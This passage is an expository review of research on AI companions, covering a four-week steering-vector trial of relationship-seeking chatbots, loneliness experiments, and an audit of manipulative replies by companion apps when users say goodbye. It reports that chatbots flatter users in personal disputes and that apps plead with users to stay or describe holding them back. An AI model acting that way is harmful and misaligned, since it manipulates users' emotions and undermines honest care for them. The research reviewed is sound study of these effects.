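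There are good reasons to let people keep an indulgent AI companion. Measured wellbeing only approximates how well a life is going, and a person may reasonably value a warm voice more than a slightly better wellbeing score. Adults are already free to choose indulgent friends. Known cases of severe harm involve a tiny share of users, and taking a model away also causes distress. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* (2025) argues that companies should not remove models without warning unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. People who have no other company may be worse off without an AI companion.

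The argument is weaker for flattery than for warmth. A person can freely choose a flattering adviser only if they know it flatters, and Cheng and colleagues' participants mostly thought it was fair. The flattery also affects the other person in the quarrel, who has no say in the settings.

Warmth and flattery can be separated, at least in writing. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the same advice in the style of a close friend, it did not detectably change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. Both depended on whether the reply took their side. A company could let adults choose as much warmth as they like and still train the model to mention the other person's point of view. Some people would probably turn that off if they could, but unlike HH's users, they would know what they were choosing.

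## A four-week trial of AI that seeks a relationship

OpenAI's HH did well in a short test but badly in the days after its release. To learn how a friendly chatbot's appeal changes over time, researchers have to follow the same people for weeks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed about 2,000 people in the UK in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, then measured whether people liked it, wanted more of it and benefited from it.

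### Liking and wanting

Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found that one can occur without the other. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, would starve beside a pile of food, yet they still showed signs of pleasure when the researchers put sugar in their mouths. Addiction can have the opposite effect, making a person crave a drug that no longer gives much pleasure.

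This matters for evolutionary traps because choices depend on wanting. If people kept returning to a companion they no longer enjoyed, boredom would not make them stop using it.

### How a steering vector sets the dose

Kirk and colleagues call a chatbot relationship-seeking if it invites a personal bond. It might joke, show emotion, claim to have had personal experiences, gradually confide in the user, or act as though it has a stake in the user's life. A developer can ask for this behaviour in a written instruction, but a user can ask the chatbot to stop, and it is hard to request a precise amount in words, such as half as much.

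The researchers therefore intervened inside the model. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of layers before it chooses the next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one of the layers:

new activations = old activations + *λv*,

where *v* is the steering vector and *λ* is the dose. A positive *λ* pushes the replies towards relationship-seeking, a negative one pushes them away from it, and zero leaves the model as it was.

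The team found *v* by training:

1. Three language models wrote thousands of pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply sought a relationship and the other avoided it.
2. The team added a provisional vector to the activations of Llama-3.1-70B and measured how much this changed the probability of each reply.
3. They adjusted the vector until adding it favoured the relationship-seeking replies and subtracting it favoured the others.

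For each pair, the quantity that training increased when the vector was added was

log[*P*ᵥ(seeking) / *P*₀(seeking)] − log[*P*ᵥ(avoiding) / *P*₀(avoiding)],

where *P*ᵥ is the probability of a reply with the vector and *P*₀ the probability without it.

In a calibration study with 297 people, the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as *λ* rose, and no less coherent. The team chose five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. They also simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its style halfway through a conversation. Strongly steered versions moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while models that relied on written instructions moved by about 4. The unsteered model also changed its style easily when asked, so the main analysis leaves out zero and compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones.

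The vector that changed the model's warmth also changed its sycophancy. The model's average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, so people with a warmer chatbot probably also had a more flattering one. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that steering a model away from sycophancy made it less warm, even when the researchers also steered it towards warmth with a vector from which they had removed the sycophancy component. Cheng and colleagues varied warmth and flattery separately by rewriting replies, but we can't tell from Kirk and colleagues' trial whether people were responding to warmth or flattery.

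### The month-long study and the single session

The studies ran from April to June 2025, and their samples matched the UK adult population on age, gender and race. A third of those who signed up for the longer study had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for this. Such use has since grown, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026).

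In the longer study, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team randomly assigned three things for each person:

- **Dose.** The chatbot had one of the five values of *λ*.
- **Topic.** Half of the participants discussed their wellbeing, careers or relationships, and half debated UK policy with a chatbot that argued in favour.
- **Memory.** Half had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and half had one that started afresh each day.

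Of the 1,996 people who began the conversations, 1,820 were still there at the end, and no group lost noticeably more people than another.

Another 1,506 people had a single 30-to-40-minute session and answered a follow-up survey after a month without the chatbot. The team randomized dose, topic and memory within this group too, but did not randomly assign people to the two studies. The comparisons between doses are therefore experimental, but differences between a month of use and a single session might reflect who signed up for each.

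### How the initial advantage shrank

The table shows average differences in the month-long study, on scales from 0 to 100. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Rating | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Emotional minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is engaging | +7.4 | +0.6* |
| The chatbot is likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| The chatbot is helpful | +0.2* | −4.3 |
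| I feel understood by it | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| I rely on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| I am comfortable confiding in it | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| It is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| I will seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

The gap in engagement ratings narrowed over time, which the averages don't show. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points.

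The gap in ratings between the friendly and relationship-avoiding versions of the chatbot narrowed partly because people tired of the friendly versions, whose rating fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month. Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people warming to the relationship-avoiding versions, whose rating rose by 0.19 points a session. If both trends continued in a straight line, the two would be equally engaging after about 12 more sessions. But changes like these often slow down, so the friendly versions might keep a small lead indefinitely.

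A company that ran a one-day test would see the full 11-point advantage, which is nearly three times the lasting one. Chai's usual tests lasted 12 hours. A longer test would have shown a smaller advantage, but it would still have favored the relationship-seeking versions, since people still found them more engaging at the end of the month.

Giving the chatbot a memory made no detectable difference to how much people liked it. They did notice the memory, rating the chatbot's apparent memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it didn't. But even among people whose chatbot had no memory, the relationship-seeking versions were rated 13 points higher on apparent memory. The chatbot's manner was apparently enough to suggest that it had been paying attention.

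### Sadness, goodbyes and future demand

The main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Ratings averaged 6 points higher for the relationship-seeking versions. Distress rose by nearly 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster at higher doses. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot.

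People felt less understood as the weeks went on, especially by the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with human relationships, in which excitement also fades but attachment normally deepens and brings benefits.

The team also wanted evidence that didn't depend on self-report. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Saying goodbye took extra time but earned no extra pay. In all, 44% said goodbye, most often to a moderately relationship-seeking version. But many also said goodbye to the coldest version, and overall the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions did not differ significantly. With the coldest version, 15.8% of people felt worse about the chatbot after saying goodbye, compared with 2% to 3.5% with the other versions.

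The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. The team did not randomize this comparison, and some people may have said goodbye only to be polite.

The strongest evidence is that people who used a relationship-seeking version for a month rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjustment for their initial answers. A single session had no detectable effect on these ratings a month later. Because the team randomly assigned people to conditions, the relationship-seeking version very probably caused the difference, although people who intend to seek AI companionship may not do so.

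These are loose measures of "wanting" as addiction researchers use the term. Participants followed a fixed schedule, so they could not show wanting by returning more often. Sadness at losing something may also reflect enjoyment of it. The trial therefore supports the claim that attachment and future demand can persist or grow while enjoyment declines a little, which is weaker than a claim of craving without pleasure.

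### The 23% who liked it less and wanted it more

Averages can't show whether liking fell and wanting rose in the same people, so Kirk and colleagues estimated a trend for each person. They measured liking by ratings of engagingness and likeability, and wanting by separation distress.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

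They describe the 23.0% as showing signals of dependency, but the main classification used only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell by a point and whose sadness rose by a point would count. Some overlap was also inevitable, because wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 41.1%. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of people would show both (0.682 × 0.411). The actual share was lower, which means that liking and wanting tended to move together.

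The difference between doses is more informative than the 23% itself. Kirk and colleagues express it as a number needed to harm, which epidemiologists use to describe how many people must be exposed to a risk for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected among the exposed − share affected in the comparison group).

With relationship-seeking versions, one more person in every 23 showed the pattern than with relationship-avoiding ones. This is a difference of 4.3 percentage points, and the published odds ratio implies that the pattern appeared in roughly 25% of the first group and 21% of the second. Emotional conversations also produced one more case in every 23 people than political ones. When the team compared people who had both a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional conversations with people who had neither, the difference was one person in 11,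 or 9 percentage points (roughly 27% compared with 18%).

The friendlier chatbot made the pattern more common, and using it for emotional conversations made it more common still. But most people who showed the pattern would probably have shown it with a cold chatbot too. The word "harm" is also misleading, because the team counted people who had a combination of two trends and did not show that they were worse off.

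### Why more warmth wasn't always better

The best-liked chatbot was moderately relationship-seeking, with a dose of 0.5. Attachment and demand for future companionship also peaked there. Apart from a constant, the curve that the researchers fitted to the ratings of appeal has the form

*aλ* − *bλ*² − *cλ*³,

where *a*, *b* and *c* are positive. Going from a dose of 0.5 to 1 doubles the gain from the first term, but it makes the second term's penalty four times as large and the third's eight times. The strongest version therefore lost more than it gained. With only five doses, the study can't locate the peak exactly.

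Kirk and colleagues compare the result to the uncanny valley, the unease people feel when a robot looks almost human. A chatbot that talks about its childhood may put people off because they know it never had one. Incoherence is a less likely explanation, since the strongest version was about as coherent as the others in the calibration study.

This counts against a simple supernormal-stimulus account, in which a stronger signal always attracts more, as stronger polarization did for mayflies. The most relationship-seeking chatbot should then have attracted people most. But the result doesn't rule out a supernormal stimulus, because the trial didn't rate human conversation on the same scale, so we can't tell whether a chatbot at a dose of 0.5 is friendlier than most friends or less friendly than any of them.

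The trial also found the peak along only one direction. The steering vector changed humour, claimed experiences, self-disclosure and probably flattery all at once. People may have disliked the invented childhood but wanted still more attention, so a different mix of traits might have appealed to them more. Training on approval could change these traits separately, increasing the parts of relationship-seeking that people like and dropping the parts they don't.

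The preferred dose may also differ between populations. Everyone in the trial lived in the UK, and *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that making a chatbot more humanlike affected engagement and trust differently around the world.

To measure how relationship-seeking commercial chatbots are, Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of 0.28, just over halfway from the unsteered Llama model to the dose that people liked best.

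Training on approval would produce a trend like this, but so would a decision by developers to make their models friendlier. Researchers could distinguish the two by watching whether the trend levels off near the preferred dose, as it should if approval is the cause and the British preference is typical.

### Emotional and social health

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social ties. Because the answers overlapped, the team combined them into one score for emotional health and one for social health.

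Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. For social health it was +0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.10. These intervals are narrow, so any effect on an average user over a month is probably very small in either direction.

People felt slightly better just after talking to a relationship-seeking version than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, by 2.5 points on the mood scale. This difference shrank over the month and did not show up in the questionnaires.

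The topic made more difference than the chatbot's manner. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. This difference doesn't show that the emotional conversations did damage, because people who had them for a month were no worse off than people who had only one session, while those who debated policy seemed slightly better off, by an estimated 0.09 standard deviations. (The published interval for that estimate, 0.08 to 0.25, is so lopsided that one of the figures may be a misprint.) Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations took time from something more beneficial, though this again relies on comparing two groups that the team did not randomize.

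The design also made some kinds of harm unlikely. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes add up to less than three and a half hours over four weeks, too little to cut much into time with friends. If companions do harm mainly by taking up time, this trial could hardly have detected it. It could also have missed serious harm to a few vulnerable people.

### The trial against the criteria for a trap

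Robertson and Hutto's criteria need two options to compare, and the trial offers two pairs. Neither of them is the pair that matters most.

| Criterion | Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding AI | Emotional or political conversation with AI | AI or human company |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer one option, or choose both equally | Higher ratings, but no choice | More appealing at first, but no choice | Not tested |
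| The options differ in benefit | No difference detected | Slight difference in emotional health | Not tested |
| The preferred option is worse | No | Perhaps, by very little | Not tested |

Like the goldeneye ducks' choice of nest sites, the comparison between chatbots does not meet the benefit criterion for an evolutionary trap. The evidence of preference is also incomplete, because each person rated only one version.

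The comparison between topics comes closer to the pattern of a trap, since people found emotional conversations more appealing at first than conversations about policy and ended up very slightly worse off. But few people choose between talking to a chatbot about their personal lives and talking to it about policy, so the more important comparison is with talking to another person.

### Later trials in 2026

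Several trials published in 2026 tested parts of the same argument with different designs. The closest is *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). For three weeks, 1,364 people in the United States discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot.

As in the British trial, the more agreeable chatbot had no distinct effect on emotional wellbeing. But people who used it reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. They also felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, whereas Kirk and colleagues' participants felt less understood as the weeks passed. The reason for the difference is unclear, but Ibrahim and colleagues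 instructed their chatbot to support people's views on their own problems, which may stay appealing longer than a friendly manner does.

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between chatbots, which the British trial had not done. 500 people talked briefly to all three chatbots, without labels, and picked one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, rather than that its advice was the most useful. This is proper evidence of preference, but only between chatbots and after a few messages.

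The small drop in social satisfaction suggests a way for a trap to form that has no obvious parallel among mayflies, since a road doesn't make the creek any worse. A chatbot that is always understanding might make friends seem less understanding, which would reduce the benefit people get from friendship even if they never gave it up. The drop was only a fifth of a standard deviation, in one of the study's exploratory measures, so the finding needs to be replicated.

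Other work supports the finding on future demand. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report on 981 people who talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3% (people could choose both). Neither figure changed much among those assigned non-personal topics, so the shift came from confiding in the chatbot rather than merely using it. Most people still wanted a human, and Shi and colleagues recorded what people said they would choose, not whom they turned to.

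*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) also found that memory had a weak effect. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. They felt closer to it each day, but no closer if it remembered them or had read a profile of them. The rate at which they revealed personal details did grow faster if the chatbot remembered them. After the five days, people were less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice than before, except in the group whose chatbot used a profile. The study had no group without a chatbot, so part of this change may have come from answering the same questions twice.

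None of these trials lasted longer than a month. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey rather than an experiment, covered 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because those users had less contact with other people, a displacement that a few minutes of use a day could not have produced. But nearly two-thirds of the original users did not answer the second survey, and some people may have turned to a companion because they were already losing touch with their friends.

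## Loneliness experiments: comparing companions with human company

A companion can be an evolutionary trap only for people who choose it over better company they could have had. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues compared chatbots with one another, so it couldn't show whether anyone does this. Other experiments have compared chatbots with people, but their results seem to disagree, partly because some researchers asked about loneliness right after a conversation and others waited two weeks.

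### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot or a stranger

The best-known evidence that companions help comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In April 2023 the researchers recruited people online to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some chatted by text with an AI companion built on GPT-3, some chatted with another participant, and some talked to the chatbot after the researchers told them it was a person. The rest watched YouTube or did nothing. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

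| Activity | People analysed | Change in loneliness | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | −6.8 | 0.25 |
| Chatbot presented as a person | 32 | −9.9 | 0.30 |
| Another participant | 46 | −7.1 | 0.24 |
| YouTube | 37 | −3.1 (could be chance) | 0.11 |
| Nothing | 58 | +4.9 | −0.15 |

The effect size gives the change in standard deviations and is positive when loneliness fell. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect.

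De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the companion relieved loneliness as well as a person did. The averages are close, but the groups were small. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests the true difference could be anywhere from 6 points in the chatbot's favour to 7 points in the person's, and either extreme would be about as large as the whole effect. The researchers also excluded 305 of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, mostly on one confusing question, though the results held when they included them.

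The human partner was a stranger doing the same paid task, which is a low standard for human company. A friend might have helped much more, but might not have been available.

Participants expected to feel lonelier after talking to the chatbot than they did, while their predictions for talking to a person were roughly right. For some people, a companion may therefore be what ecologists call an undervalued resource, an option that is better than it appears to be.

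### A week with the same chatbot

De Freitas and colleagues ran a longer study in April 2024 with a GPT-4 chatbot that had a memory. For seven days, 314 people talked to it for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only answered questions about loneliness. On average, users' loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it (*d* = 0.20), which left them about 5.5 points less lonely than the comparison group.

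This relief doesn't seem to have lasted from one day to the next. Chatbot users began their sessions with an average loneliness score of 36.6, no better than the comparison group's scores of 33 to 37 on the three days the paper reports. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, and no faster among people who had the chatbot. The study had no group that talked to a person, so it can't show whether human company would have had a more lasting effect.

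De Freitas and colleagues gave the same model three sets of instructions in another experiment, with 1,381 people, which helps explain the relief. The model reduced loneliness by 8.7 points as a caring companion and by 2.1 points as a formal assistant. It made no difference when it could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Feeling heard accounted for more of the companion's advantage than its competence did. But approval training could strengthen this kind of cue, so a loneliness score taken minutes later may reflect the cue more than any lasting benefit.

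### Two weeks of texting a fellow student

In a longer experiment, Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). One group texted another new student they didn't know, one texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, and one wrote a single sentence in a journal.

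Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did, although students were in a less negative mood after talking to it than after writing their sentence. These results fit fairly well with the week-long study, which also found relief soon after a conversation but did not find that it built up.

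Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so warmth can't explain the difference. Two other explanations seem plausible. The students showed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, so they may have missed the experience of supporting someone. A fellow student can also become a friend or invite you to a study group. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details to stay in touch, while very few of Sam's users kept talking to it.

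The trial therefore meets only half of the definition of a trap, in which an animal prefers the option that is worse for it. Human company was better for the students, but they were also more likely to continue with it. Each student had only one kind of partner, so the trial didn't directly test choice, but it counts against the idea that warmth alone will draw people away from each other.

There are some reasons for caution. The human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory, which may have helped them trust each other, and few of the students were severely lonely. The researchers also found each student a partner who had agreed to reply. Fisher writes in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that humans make better companions "only if we ask people to show up". Outside an experiment, a lonely student has to find someone and risk being ignored.

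### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In a longer trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Shi and colleagues' finding that confiding in ChatGPT made people more willing to choose AI evidently comes from the same trial.

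On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month and socialised slightly less. These changes are weak evidence of the chatbots' effects, because every group used a chatbot and the time of year could explain both changes. The differences between groups are more informative, but they are easy to confuse with the trial's most widely reported finding, that heavy users were lonelier.

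| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Randomised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | Yes |
| Expressive voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | Yes |
| Personal instead of open-ended topics | +0.03 | −0.06 | Yes |
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | No |

The differences in the first three rows are very small, at most about a twentieth of a standard deviation for loneliness. The last row is a slope rather than a difference between groups. People who spent longer with the chatbot also socialised less, but they chose how long to talk, and the average was only 5.3 minutes a day.

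Even the apparent benefit of voice is doubtful. Fang and colleagues adjusted their comparisons for time spent, but the voices themselves led people to spend longer. Six minutes a day was typical for users of the expressive voice, so the adjustment compares them with text users who were unusually keen for their group. If keen users tend to be lonelier for other reasons, this makes text look worse than it is. Users of the neutral voice spent 1.2 minutes a day longer than text users. If the loneliness slope of 0.03 is per minute, as the graphs suggest, the adjustment alone could produce a difference of about 0.04 (1.2 × 0.03), which is the whole reported benefit.

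### Why heavy users may be lonelier

Companions might make people lonely, or lonely people might choose companions. Let *L* be a person's loneliness and *C* the amount they use a chatbot. If loneliness causes use, then

*C* = *aL* + unrelated influences, which gives cov(*C*, *L*) = *a* × var(*L*).

If use causes loneliness, then

*L* = *bC* + unrelated influences, which gives cov(*C*, *L*) = *b* × var(*C*).

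Here var measures how much a quantity varies between people, and cov measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance is positive in both cases, so a single survey can't distinguish them. Both processes could also occur at once, or a third factor, such as a bereavement, could increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps but doesn't account for events during the study. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week will probably talk to the chatbot more and finish the month lonelier, even if the chatbot has no effect.

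In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 regular users of AI companions. They found that companion use did not directly predict loneliness in a model that included personality and the size of users' social networks.

Random assignment can separate the two explanations because who uses the chatbot no longer depends on how lonely people already are. Researchers can give a chatbot to people who weren't using one or take it away from people who were. Repeated surveys are weaker evidence, but they can show whether a change in use tends to come before or after a change in loneliness.

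### Following users over time, and taking AI away

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. When people used chatbots more for company, they later felt more emotionally isolated. People who felt isolated also later used chatbots more, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

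This suggests that selection occurs and that causation is possible but less certain. Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question, and they urge caution because the analysis was exploratory.

*Living with AI Companions*, the survey of Character.AI users, reported that app use displaced time with people, but this is also uncertain. The researchers measured in-person time only in the second round, so people who already had little company may have kept using the app. The link to wellbeing through reduced human contact was also very weak, with each additional standard deviation of use associated with wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower.

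In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either talk to the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, they found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. A trial of this size could easily miss a small effect, but the result doesn't support the idea that three weeks with a companion generally harms a person's social life.

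Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked for cheating.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 |
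| Social support | +0.10 |
| Time spent socialising | +0.13 (could be chance) |
| Emotional state and general wellbeing | No clear effect |

The reduction in loneliness would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Among those who answered a follow-up survey, it was still present two weeks after the experiment. The gap in time spent socialising also widened over the fortnight, although the average difference was uncertain.

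This is good evidence that AI use can displace human contact, but it isn't evidence about companions. For 84% of participants, productivity was the most frequent reason for using ChatGPT, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. A chatbot can evidently reduce people's contact with others even if they never treat it as a friend, simply because it is quicker to ask.

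Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a trap. Participants had been using AI when other people were often available to help, and giving it up improved two of the three components of benefit, loneliness and contact with people, without detectably harming the third. But they presumably used ChatGPT because it was good at the work, and measures of loneliness don't capture that benefit. They also knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their answers, and more people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%).

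Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part in the experiment, so it probably missed those most attached to AI. Loneliness fell more among participants with older ChatGPT accounts, but the size of the drop was unrelated to how much time they spent on ChatGPT each day. People may build AI into their routines over time, which would help explain why giving it up had an effect when three weeks with Replika did not.

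### People with little human company

None of this shows that an AI companion is a mistake for someone who has nobody else. By Robertson and Hutto's criteria, such a person is not in a trap if the companion is better than being alone. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but shouldn't replace proper meals.

The difficulty is that a companion might also affect whether someone finds human company later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that being alone has a benefit of 0, a companion 0.2 and good human company 1. Let *q* be the chance that a lonely person will find good company without a chatbot and *r* the chance with one. The expected benefits are

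without a companion: *q*

with a companion: *r* + 0.2(1 − *r*).

If *q* is 0.5, the companion makes the person worse off only if it reduces their chance of finding company below 0.375. If *q* is 0.1, perhaps because the person is housebound and knows hardly anyone, the companion leaves them better off even if it removes that chance altogether. But if the companion has no lasting benefit, as Li's trial suggests for students, any reduction in their chance of finding company makes them worse off.

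Evidence on older people, the group that matters most here, is limited. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three randomised trials with 190 participants. The average effect was a reduction in loneliness of 0.67 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the trials don't establish whether the agents reduce or increase loneliness. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a more encouraging study of 60 older people who lived alone. Over two months, loneliness, isolation and depression improved more in the half who had a care robot than in the other half. Other robot studies in the same review found no clear benefit.

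Talking machines can help some disabled people in ways that a loneliness score would not measure. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, point out that even simple voice assistants can help autistic adolescents and people with multiple sclerosis or limited mobility. They define harm by comparison with having either no companion or a more responsibly designed one. By that definition, a companion could improve an isolated person's life and still harm them, for instance by discouraging a visit that a better companion would have encouraged.

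Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes lower self-reported wellbeing among users with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions. This is a correlation, and people in the worst situations may be the most likely to seek support, but it is a reason not to assume that companions work well for everyone who lacks company.

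Socially anxious people are a harder case because they may have company available but find it frightening. If phoning a friend would really be miserable, the friend is not much of an alternative that evening. But people also misjudge how conversations will go. De Freitas and colleagues cite research showing that people avoid deep conversations with those they know less well because they underestimate how receptive the other person will be. Someone who chooses a chatbot for that reason is passing over a better option because of a mistaken fear of people, rather than because the chatbot is irresistible, so making the chatbot less warm would not correct the mistake.

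### Practice or displacement

A chatbot might help an anxious person by letting them rehearse. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, and the other half used AI for something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The chatbot's positive manner had no effect on how they rated the real conversation, so it didn't seem to lead to disappointment. Dunn thinks the chatbot mainly helped people work out how to begin.

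The evidence for displacement is less direct. Li's students offered the chatbot Sam much less empathy than they offered each other, so two weeks with it gave them less practice at supporting someone. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, about 8% of the written comments from people who gave up AI for two weeks mentioned turning to others instead of AI for help or interaction. Ibrahim and colleagues found that social satisfaction dropped slightly among users of a sycophantic chatbot, which could also eventually make people less inclined to practise.

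These results suggest that the effect depends on what the conversation is for, although they don't measure social skill itself. Maheshka and colleagues' participants were preparing to talk to a particular person, while Sam's users were talking to Sam.

Even a companion that acts as a coach may not reliably lead people back to others. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 248,830 Reddit posts about AI companions. Users credited AI coaches with personal growth, but the researchers also linked coaches to disruption of daily life and offline relationships more often than AI romantic partners. The researchers used language models to infer much of this from what people chose to post, so the study can't show how common such disruption is or whether the coaching caused it.

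## What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Time spent with an AI companion is a poor guide to how much people prefer it, partly because they spend some of that time trying to leave. Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, as they would to a person. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer chatbots. In the longest conversations, the share could exceed half. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, and De Freitas points out in Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that a company that makes money from engagement will be tempted to use that moment.

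### The audit of six apps

The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in chats with companions on six popular apps. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers classified the companion's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app.

| App | Replies that used a manipulative tactic |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
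| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. None of the farewells came from real users who were leaving, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells".

The definition of manipulation is also broad. The most common tactic, in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as polite hosts also do. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for chatbots, similarly counts "Come back anytime" as an engagement hook. The more troubling replies, which pleaded with the user to stay or described physically holding them back, made up about 13% of all replies from the five apps, or slightly less if some did both.

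### Why people stayed

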